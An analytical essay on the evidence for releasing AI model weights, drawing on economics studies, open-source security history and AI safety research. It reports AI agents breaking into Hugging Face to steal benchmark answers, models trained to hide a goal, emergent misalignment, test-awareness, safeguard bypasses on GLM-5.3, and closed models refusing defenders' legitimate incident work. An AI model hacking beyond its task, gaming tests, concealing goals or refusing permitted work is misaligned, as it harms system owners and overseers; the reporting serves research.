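The case for open models depends on outsiders using what developers share, and on sharing not discouraging people from doing the original work. Economists have tested both assumptions outside AI. In one study they randomly assigned programmers to different sharing rules, and in several others they studied what happened when a research material became easier to obtain. The closest test on an AI model is a small auditing exercise in which some teams had much more access than others.

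### A programming contest with different sharing rules

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) compared two rules for when inventors share their work. Under final disclosure, people share finished work, as scientists do in journal articles. Under intermediate disclosure, they share work in progress, as programmers do in many open-source projects. Outside an experiment, each rule comes with its own professions, rewards and habits, so its effect is hard to isolate. Boudreau and Lakhani therefore ran a contest that varied the rule and kept most other things the same.

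The contest ran for two weeks on TopCoder, where programmers compete to solve software problems. The problem, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that worked out which gene segments had combined to form each of 100,000 genetic sequences. The platform ran each submission and returned a score for speed and accuracy. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the 733 people who signed up by their past results, then went down the list three at a time, randomly assigning one person from each trio to each of three groups.

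In one group, contestants worked alone and saw only each other's scores until the contest ended. In another, contestants could read the full code of every program as soon as somebody submitted it. A third group worked alone for the first week and shared everything in the second. Each group competed for $2,000. When contestants worked alone, the five best each week took all the money. When they shared, the five best took half, and the rest went to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

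| | Shared at the end | Shared from the second week | Shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Of the 33 contestants who submitted programs under immediate sharing, 30 read other people's code, and they opened about 34 programs each. Their scores tended to rise together because each person could start from the best program so far. Stronger contestants benefited most. The 90th-percentile score was 94 with immediate sharing and 47 without it, but the median contestant did slightly worse with sharing.

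Sharing also reduced effort. Fewer people entered, and those who did submitted about three programs each, compared with seven in the group that worked alone. They also reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14, although only 60% of contestants answered that question. Another 46 people read other contestants' code but never submitted anything. Some were probably curious or wanted to learn, and others may have looked at the leading programs and decided they couldn't win.

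To measure variety, three experts checked each program for ten basic techniques, and Boudreau and Lakhani counted each combination of techniques as a separate approach. Contestants who shared immediately tried 19 approaches, compared with 27 for those who worked alone. Their submissions were also more concentrated on a few approaches, as measured by the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squared share of submissions that used each approach. The index was 0.149 with sharing and 0.099 without, about the same as if submissions were spread evenly over seven approaches with sharing and ten without.

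Part of this difference is due to the number of submissions. The sharing group submitted 99 programs and the other group 319, so the sharing group had fewer chances to try something new, although it tried more approaches per program. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that they cannot rule out lower effort as another cause. They also note that every program in the sharing group used an approach from the better half of all those tried. But they ranked approaches by the best score anyone achieved with them, and sharing raised the best scores, so an approach may have ranked highly because the sharing group had refined it.

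The main weakness of the design is that each rule had only one group. If one contestant had posted an excellent program on the first day, everyone in the sharing group could have copied it, and the whole group would have looked good for a reason unrelated to the rule. The group that switched to sharing in the second week gives some reassurance, since it fell between the other two on entry, submissions, approaches and best score. First place also paid half as much under the sharing rule, so some people may have stayed away because of the money rather than because others could see their code. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that early sharing generally produces better solutions. They put more weight on the trade-off that early sharing lets people reuse more but gives them less reason to contribute.

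### What the contest implies for unsolved safety problems

Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that early sharing suits problems where people already know the best approach and mainly need to refine it. When nobody knows what will work, teams working separately may do better because they try more approaches. The Innovation Growth Lab draws the same lesson for policymakers in its summary of the experiment.

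Some AI safety problems resemble the contest. If developers want a model to refuse a fixed list of dangerous requests, many teams can work on the same test, see which method scores best and improve it. But researchers have no established method for detecting whether a model conceals a goal. If they all see the same promising early result, they may spend years improving a method that eventually fails.

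A field that tries more approaches to an unsolved problem is more likely to find one that works. If, hypothetically, each approach independently had a 2% chance of working, a field that tried 27 approaches would have a 42% chance of at least one success, compared with 32% for a field that tried 19. However, somebody also has to recognise the approach that works and develop it far enough to be useful. The contestants who worked alone tried the most approaches, but their best score was the lowest of the groups compared, partly because they couldn't improve on each other's good ideas.

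Teams could compromise by working separately at first and sharing everything at an agreed date. Contestants who did this tried 25 approaches, nearly as many as those who never shared, and reached a best score of 83. This result is only suggestive because it comes from a single group, but the compromise would be cheap for a research funder to try. A funder could also pay people for contributing, whether or not they win. Boudreau and Lakhani note that the scientists in the Human Genome Project, who agreed to publish their results almost immediately, had guaranteed funding.

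The automatic score also mattered because it let contestants tell at once whose code was worth copying, which safety researchers often cannot do. A training method may appear to make a model honest when it has only taught the model to recognise the test. If researchers share such a result early and others adopt the method, the error spreads before anyone discovers it. But early sharing can also include failed attempts, which journal articles often leave out, and a record of these could steer people towards untried methods. Boudreau and Lakhani considered this possibility before the contest, but the contestants who shared converged on what already worked.

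### An audit of a model with a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a concealed fault in an AI model. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, built the fault themselves so that they would know the right answer. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A language model can learn to get high scores from the reward model in ways that people would not want, and the researchers used this weakness to create the fault.

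The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of scoring well with reward models and not just a set of separate behaviours. They also trained it not to reveal this goal.

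Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three that had the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which had only black-box access like an ordinary customer, did not. The successful teams combined several methods, including interpreting the model's internal activity, trying to provoke revealing answers, and searching the training data.

The team that failed had the least access, as one would expect if access helps auditors, but four teams are too few to establish that it does. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, such as less experience or bad luck, that team would still be the one with the least access one time in four. With three teams given full access and three not, a result in which all of the first group succeeded and all of the second failed would still occur by chance one time in 20.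 With five teams in each group, it would occur by chance one time in 252.

Some of the experiment's limitations would remain even with more teams. The three successful teams received the weights and the training data together, so their success does not show which was more useful. The data may have been unusually helpful, because they contained documents about the errors that the model had learned to exploit. Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model gets no training data, and so has less to work with than these teams did. The developer gave the teams their access privately, so the experiment is evidence for structured access at least as much as for public release. Finally, auditors who join an exercise of this kind expect to find something, which auditors of an ordinary model cannot assume.

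Later work has made such audits easier to repeat. Researchers planted the same kind of goal in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and released the modified model so that others could practise auditing it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides dozens of open models with different planted behaviours and uses an AI agent as the auditor instead of human teams. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that needed only the model's outputs. Tools that worked well in isolated tests often failed to help the agent complete an audit.

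The *AuditBench* result weakens the idea that auditors need the weights to succeed, which is the simplest reading of the first experiment. The training data may have made most of the difference in that experiment, or human experts may make better use of a model's internals than an automated agent does. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give comparable auditors the weights alone, the data alone, both or neither, and repeat this on many models.

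### Easier access to laboratory mice

Natural experiments in other sciences have provided larger samples. In these, a rule change outside the researchers' control creates groups that they can compare. The best-known example on openness involves mice genetically engineered to study cancer and other diseases.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice. The Onco method inserted genes that made mice prone to cancer, and the Cre-lox method switched off a gene in a chosen tissue. Academics who wanted to use these mice with DuPont's permission had to report their progress to the company every year, limit how they shared the mice with colleagues, and give DuPont a share of revenue from any resulting commercial product. A third method, knock-out, deletes a gene. The University of Utah held a patent on it but never enforced the patent against other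 researchers.

In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that removed most of these restrictions for academics. Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, also received permission to breed and distribute Cre-lox animals. According to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*, the terms preserved DuPont's ability to earn money from commercial uses.

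*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used these agreements to estimate how easier access affects later research. Scientists who create a new mouse publish an article describing it, and other scientists usually cite that article when they use the mouse, so citations give a rough record of who used each mouse and for what. The sample covered 2,171 mice, and only those made with DuPont's two methods became easier to obtain.

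Citations to an article normally change as it ages, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Murray and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose that citations to the DuPont mice fell 9%, from 20 a year to 18.2, while citations to the other mice fell 30%, from 20 to 14. Citations to the DuPont mice would then be 30% higher than if they had followed the same path as the others, because 18.2 is 30% more than 14.

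In an earlier draft of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) found that once the agreements had been in force long enough to influence published work, citations to the DuPont mice were about 30% higher than expected from the comparison. The increase was 22% in the first three years after that point and 43% later. If researchers had only been holding back finished projects until access improved, the increase should have faded as they published the backlog.

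Much of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not previously cited a given mouse rose by 38%, while those by scientists who had cited it before rose by 13%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Murray and colleagues also found that subject keywords that had never before appeared in articles citing a given mouse rose by 26%, while familiar keywords did not increase. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) suggests that a laboratory with an established project would pay for access, but one with a speculative idea might not want to pay a large upfront cost for an experiment that could lead nowhere.

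The published version also addresses the concern that openness discourages invention. Murray and colleagues found no drop in the creation of new mice, which might have occurred if scientists or companies had expected to earn less from them. However, most of these scientists worked at universities, where they get credit when others use their mice, and DuPont kept its commercial rights. A company that had to give up its main product might react differently.

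The comparison is quite convincing because the researchers who made or used the mice did not choose the date of the agreements, and because knock-out mice were similar research tools. Murray and colleagues also found no sign that the groups were already diverging before the agreements. But only 130 of the 2,171 mice became more accessible, and only 28 of those came from the Cre-lox method, so the estimates of yearly differences were imprecise. Some scientists had already been sharing mice informally, and the Jackson Laboratory had been supplying Onco mice without DuPont's approval since the early 1990s. The agreements therefore replaced limited and legally risky access with easy access, which is a smaller change than opening something that no outsider could use.

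### Celera's genes and the Human Genome Project

The race to read the human genome is a natural experiment with more material and better measures of later outcomes. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium, began work in 1990. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter helped set up a private company, Celera, that planned to finish the same job in three years. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped, while the public project continued and announced the complete sequence in April 2003.

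At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the heads of the Human Genome Project's largest laboratories agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours, where anyone could use them. The previous American policy had allowed six months. Laboratories that broke the Bermuda rules could expect reviewers to hold it against them when they next applied for a grant. More than 1,000 scientists in at least 19 countries worked under the rules, according to Boudreau and Lakhani.

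Celera let academics use its data free of charge for non-commercial research but did not let them pass the data on. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003. Because Celera's restrictions were temporary, Williams (2012) was able to study their effect in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*. She identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that only Celera had sequenced in 2001. Under the Bermuda rules, each became free to use when the public project sequenced it again.

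In the raw comparison, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene by 2009, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes first sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. If the Celera genes had matched the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests.

Part of that gap reflects which genes Celera sequenced rather than the terms it set. The public project had deliberately targeted some medically important genes, such as the one involved in Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. Consistent with this, Williams found that scientists had published less about the Celera genes even before anyone sequenced them. When she accounted for these earlier papers, the estimated reductions shrank to roughly 20 to 30%.

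Williams then checked the result in two ways that avoided comparing Celera's genes with more promising ones. She first followed each Celera gene over time and found that researchers published papers about it more often once it entered the public domain. The increase lasted, so it was not just a burst of articles that researchers had been holding back.

She also compared Celera genes with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and she found no evidence in older publications that it had sequenced the more promising ones first. The genes that stayed restricted for an extra year soon attracted about as many new papers a year as the others. But several years later, scientists had still linked fewer of them to a disease or other trait. The pattern is consistent with an extra year of restriction permanently delaying knowledge about the genes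 by about a year.

These checks make selection a much less likely explanation. The restrictions were mild, since academics could read the data without paying, but Williams suggests that the problem was bargaining over licences. A company that developed a test usually negotiated its licence after spending money on research, when Celera could demand a high price. Some companies may have avoided the genes for that reason. The nearest equivalent in AI is a downloadable model whose licence limits commercial use, which could discourage some work even though anyone can inspect the weights.

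Williams's result concerns what happens to a discovery once it exists. She did not try to determine whether the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its schedule forward after Celera appeared, and many observers attributed this to the competition. If they were right, a company that hoped to profit from restricted data may have helped everyone get open data sooner. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward, such as a government buying the data and releasing them, might have been better than Celera's exclusive rights.

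### Deposits in biological resource centres

Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011). These centres store living materials such as cell lines and bacteria, check that they are correctly labelled, and supply them to other scientists. Without such a centre, a scientist who wants the material from a published experiment has to ask the original laboratory, which may be slow to reply or may no longer have it.

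Materials in these centres could attract more use because they are easier to obtain or because scientists tend to deposit their most valuable materials. Furman and Stern separated these explanations by studying collections that moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to how promising any particular material was. They compared citations to the associated articles before and after the move with citations to similar articles. Boudreau and Lakhani summarise the result as an increase in reuse "by wide margins". Murray and colleagues later adapted the method for their study of mice.

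However, besides removing a restriction, a resource centre keeps materials alive and checks their identity, and either service could account for part of the increase. The result therefore applies more closely to a well-maintained repository of models, test data and code than to model weights that developers upload without documentation or a stable version.

### Why variety fell in the contest and rose with the mice

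The studies broadly agree that people do more with materials and results when they can obtain them easily. Academics used the DuPont mice more after the agreements, scientists and companies did more with genes once the genes entered the public domain, and contestants who could read each other's code used it constantly. Williams points out that the effect she estimated for genes, 20 to 30%, is close to the 20 to 40% increase that Murray and colleagues found for the mice.

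Sharing narrowed the range of approaches in the contest, while access to the mice widened the range of research. The most likely reason for the difference is that people were sharing different things. Contestants saw unfinished answers to one problem with one scoring rule, so copying the leader was usually sensible. A mouse is a tool that a cancer researcher and a brain researcher can use for unrelated purposes, and neither gains much by copying the other. The studies also measured variety differently. Boudreau and Lakhani counted methods for solving a single problem, while Murray and colleagues counted topics. A field could spread to many new topics while everyone in it used the same method.

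Newcomers also had little chance to change the contest's result, because Boudreau and Lakhani had fixed the membership of each group before it began and everyone had the problem from the start. The DuPont agreements let in scientists who had previously stayed away, and their work took years to appear. A two-week experiment captures people's immediate response to sharing better than the arrival of new people.

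If this explanation is right, an open-weight model should increase the variety of safety research roughly as the mice did, because researchers can use it to study many different questions. A public leaderboard with everyone's latest code for one safety test should have an effect more like the contest's. A project could release a finished model for general use and also ask separate teams to work on a difficult problem for several months before they see each other's results.

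### Why none of these studies measures safety

The studies measured scores, citations, diagnostic tests and whether auditors found a planted goal. None followed an AI system in use to see whether openness reduced accidents or misuse. The diagnostic tests in Williams's study are the closest measure of an effect on the public, but she did not measure whether patients became healthier. The audit ended once the teams identified the goal, so nobody had to repair the model or persuade users to install a corrected version.

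The economists also had good reason to treat extra research as a benefit, because few people could do serious harm with an engineered mouse or the sequence of a human gene. With a capable AI model, counting new papers or adapted models would not show how much of the extra work was harmful.

A direct test would be hard to run. Researchers cannot release a model's weights to a random half of the public, because the other half would soon obtain copies. They could randomly assign structured access, or release similar models at different times, but serious incidents may be too rare for a clear comparison. If 2% of deployed models caused a serious incident each year and openness cut this to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

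Counting faults would be more realistic. Researchers could recruit a few dozen developers, give outside auditors full access to a random half of their models and ordinary customer access to the rest, and record how many serious faults the developers had fixed for users after six months. The trial would still cover only developers who agreed to take part, and it would test access for auditors, not public release.

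## Observation of open software and released AI models

Nobody has run such a trial on AI models, but programmers have published source code for decades, and researchers have studied how quickly people find its flaws. Their results can be used to check Raymond's claim that enough readers make every bug easy to find.

### How long flaws last in published code

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and regularly audit their own code. They traced 140 security flaws, reported over seven and a half years, back to the versions that introduced them. About 62% were already there when the study period began in 1998. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over the years, which suggests that the code was getting safer. But it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them, not counting the time they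 had existed before 1998.

Reports may also have become less frequent because fewer people were looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no measure of that effort. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, since few projects audit their code so thoroughly. The study shows that scrutiny of open code can work but is slow even when the developers are committed to it. It doesn't show whether closed software does better or worse.

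In *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams used the change records of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to count how many developers had edited each file. Files edited by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files edited by fewer. Too many people editing the same code may introduce mistakes. But files with many editors also tend to be larger and more complicated, and they probably attract more attention from people looking for flaws. The study counted editors rather than readers, so it doesn't refute Raymond, but it does mean that a long list of contributors is poor evidence that a file is safe.

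### Heartbleed and xz

In April 2014 a Google engineer and a Finnish security company, Codenomicon, independently found a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw, called Heartbleed, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code had been public for two years. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote afterwards that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. After Heartbleed, several large technology companies that depended on OpenSSL agreed to help pay for its upkeep.

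A fix was available at once, but many server operators did not install it. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable some weeks later and emailed a randomly chosen half of the operators. A single email raised the repair rate by almost half, from 26.8% among operators who were not contacted to about 39.5% among those who were, but most recipients had still not fixed their servers when the researchers checked.

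Xz is a compression tool that most versions of Linux include, and one unpaid developer maintained it. Over more than two years, an attacker using the name Jia Tan volunteered useful work on this open project, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to hand over some control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions and, in 2024, hid a backdoor in two of them, partly in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on his machine were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings about five weeks after the first infected version came out, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted it.

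Freund's discovery is a success for openness, because he could read the code and trace the problem to its source. It also depended on luck, since he was measuring the speed of something else at the time. The attacker got in because the project accepted outside contributions and its maintainer was short of help.

In all these cases somebody had a reason to look. OpenBSD's developers cared about security, Google and Codenomicon paid people to test software, and Freund wanted to know why his computer was slow. Nearly all of OpenSSL's millions of users assumed that somebody else was checking it. People also need a reason to repair flaws, as the operators who ignored Durumeric's emails show. Similarly, a public AI model will probably get useful scrutiny only if somebody pays for the work or wants the answer badly enough to do it unpaid.

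### Findings that researchers made with open weights

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model trained to do one narrow bad thing may start to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't been told about. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, for instance by recommending that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions.

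GPT-4o is a closed model, and Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it through a service that OpenAI sells. The discovery therefore did not need downloadable weights, although they also found a weaker form of the effect in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Weights became important when people tried to explain the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues repeated the result in three families of open-weight models, some with only half a billion parameters, by training them on bad medical advice and other harmful text instead of code. They then measured the average difference between a model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers, and treated it as a direction in that activity. When they removed this direction from other models, including ones trained on different harmful text, much of the bad behaviour disappeared.

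Nobody can do that kind of experiment by sending questions to a closed service. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a similar experiment that OpenAI's researchers did inside GPT-4o. They found internal features that controlled the behaviour, including one associated with toxic characters, and showed that a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model. The finding has therefore held up across independent groups and in both open and closed models, but outsiders can repeat the internal analysis only on the open ones.

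Researchers have also used open-weight models to study whether a model can tell when it is being tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Jord Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and found that the classifier could distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. A separate group later looked for the same signal in 15 open-weight models from four families and found that it was stronger in larger models.

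A classifier could be picking up a difference in style, since test questions often look artificial, and the model may not act on the difference at all. Anthropic's report on its closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives evidence that similar internal signals can affect behaviour. The company could experiment on its own weights, and when its researchers suppressed the signals, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This matters for whether safety tests can be trusted, and without open models, outsiders would have had difficulty establishing that such signals exist.

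Developers of closed models sometimes study open ones too. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) examines how traits such as flattery appear in a model's internal activity. It used open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, so other researchers can rerun the experiments on the same weights.

These examples support the claim that open weights make some safety research possible, but they are weaker evidence that the research covers the models that matter most. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the eight highest-ranked models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed. Findings from open models often apply to closed ones, as they did here, but somebody inside a closed company still has to check. It is also hard to say how many accidents, if any, these discoveries have prevented.

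### The Hugging Face breach from the defenders' side

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an open-weight model helping people during an emergency. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruders got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the site's dataset-processing software. As with xz, they entered through a channel meant for outside contributions. They then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

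The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI gave the same explanation.

Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. To work out what the agents had done, its staff planned to have AI models read the log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

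The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI had released a month earlier, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company, which would have been an advantage even if the closed models had been usable for this work.

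Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. However, Fortune's wording suggests that the closed models did some of the work, and Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI, which had little to gain from saying so, confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun its investigation with open models before OpenAI's teams made contact.

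In this incident, safeguards on closed models got in the way of legitimate defenders during a real attack, and an open-weight model did the job. A single incident can't show how often this happens, and this one doesn't show that open weights were the only solution. A provider might have unblocked an approved customer, and human analysts could have finished the work more slowly, though how much damage the extra days would have caused is unknown. Hugging Face also has plenty of computing power and many AI specialists, whereas a small hospital under attack may have neither.

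The resulting practical advice is still sensible. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns them not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material.

The attack complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate over release. The agents ran on closed models, so keeping weights private did not prevent it. But GLM-5.2 was useful largely because it would handle material that other models refused, and attackers can download it too. Days before the breach, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working cyberattacks.

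### Removed safeguards and permanent copies

The critics' point that attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards is well supported. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make this difficult and expensive.

Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Many of the people who make or download these models probably have harmless reasons, such as security testing or irritation with needless refusals. But modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is the clearest case of serious harm from open weights, and it did not require models close to the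 frontier.

Casper and colleagues also give an example of why it matters that nobody can recall an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If people had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year, the company could have published a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the original. People were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

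Filtering the training data may give more lasting protection. Casper and colleagues describe promising results in filtering out whole areas of dangerous knowledge, including work by EleutherAI and AISI, but filtering seems to do little about simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether it can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, a model trained without information about attacks would have been little help to Hugging Face.

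Their paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems of this kind. Its contributors include people from Hugging Face and AISI, so it isn't simply a case for or against release. They conclude that developers should share their methods and test results as well as their weights, because other researchers can't improve a safeguard without knowing how it was built.

### How far open models trail closed ones

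These drawbacks grow as open-weight models become more capable. The estimate that the best ones trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks comes from AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On tasks that test a single skill, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer exercises, which are more like a real attack and require a model to work through a simulated network by itself, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

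CAISI made its own measurements and also compared GLM-5.2's cyber skills with those of Opus 4.6. The estimate is more credible because two governments' testers agree, but both tested the same model, and one strong release can change the estimate.

The gap between open and closed models had already been small in at least one other dangerous field, biology. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory problems, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. Other open-weight models of the time did about as well, so releasing gpt-oss-120b added less risk than its score alone suggests. A high score on these questions also doesn't mean that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

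The gap gives defenders time to use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. For this purpose, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access in 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Each one still needs a fix, which users then have to install, as Heartbleed showed. A few months may be enough for a web browser that updates itself but far too little for a factory's control system.

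### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, argued in late September 2026 that this period was over. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 (14%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of tasks and Mythos at 6%. Two other leading open-weight models scored zero, so open-weight models in general did not have this ability at the time of the tests.

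The complaint also concerned GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. After they altered GLM-5.3's weights, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kumari adds that the altered model could still do most normal tasks.

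Few people dispute how capable GLM-5.3 is, although Anthropic was testing a competitor's product. Z.AI had advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and Axios reported that this was higher than the scores of Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading public models. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Tom's Hardware considered the removal of the safeguards less significant, because versions of open models without refusals were already common on Hugging Face and running GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power. The method was therefore not new, but applying it to a much more capable model still adds risk. The need for computing power will stop many amateurs but not a well-funded criminal group, which can rent or steal it. There is also a smaller version of the model, which Anthropic's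 researchers used to turn two publicly known flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees.

Z.AI justified the release by arguing that defenders need the same abilities. According to Baptista and Chen, it said that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools, and that a few closed companies should not control those tools. Such developers and teams maintain programs like xz, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders. Neither company has published an estimate of how much each group gains.

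Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, replied to Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, he argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. Asking for evidence of real attacks is reasonable, since Anthropic's evidence came entirely from tests.

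However, the absence of known attacks over such a short period is weak evidence of safety. Even if every serious attack with GLM-5.3 became public immediately, seeing none in five and a half weeks would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 28 a year. Many attacks would actually stay hidden or come to light months later. Victims may also be unable to identify the model, even with a detailed record. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events, but when it first disclosed its breach, it could not tell whether the model involved was closed or open-weight. If investigators could identify the model in one attack out of ten, there would be a 59% chance that they would attribute none of five GLM-5.3 attacks to that model.

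### Harm prevented and harm enabled

Settling the argument would require comparing the harm that open models prevent with the harm they enable, and neither is easy to observe. There is no incident to count when a maintainer fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, and usually no provider has a record of a criminal using a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues say that open-weight models are used in so many places that their effects are difficult to study and their harms difficult to weigh against their benefits. Bengio and colleagues find that the harm from crimes involving AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is "remains limited".

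Counting good and bad uses is not enough, because some uses have much larger effects than others. If an open model saves a thousand defenders $10,000 each and enables one attack that costs $20 million, it causes a net loss of $10 million, even though good uses outnumber bad ones by a thousand to one. The result would change if the attacker could have done the same thing with a closed model, which is why marginal risk matters. Zhang notes that these comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish, and proposes that testers specify in advance the kind of attacker they are considering, including the attacker's skills, money and time.

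Investigators could collect some of the missing data after each serious incident. They could record which model the attacker used, whether its safeguards had been removed, and whether a closed model would have done the same job. They could also record which models the defenders tried, what those models refused to do, and how much time the other models saved. Hugging Face published most of this information about the defenders within days. The information about the attacker became known only because the attacker was a company willing to identify itself.

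## Publication counts and surveys: who takes part and what can be repeated

Supporters of openness also claim that it brings more people into research and lets them repeat each other's work. These claims are easier to check than claims about harm, because papers, models and edits leave public records. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that releasing weights increases the number of people able to study a model. Counts can show how many of them do so.

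### Open-weight models in published research

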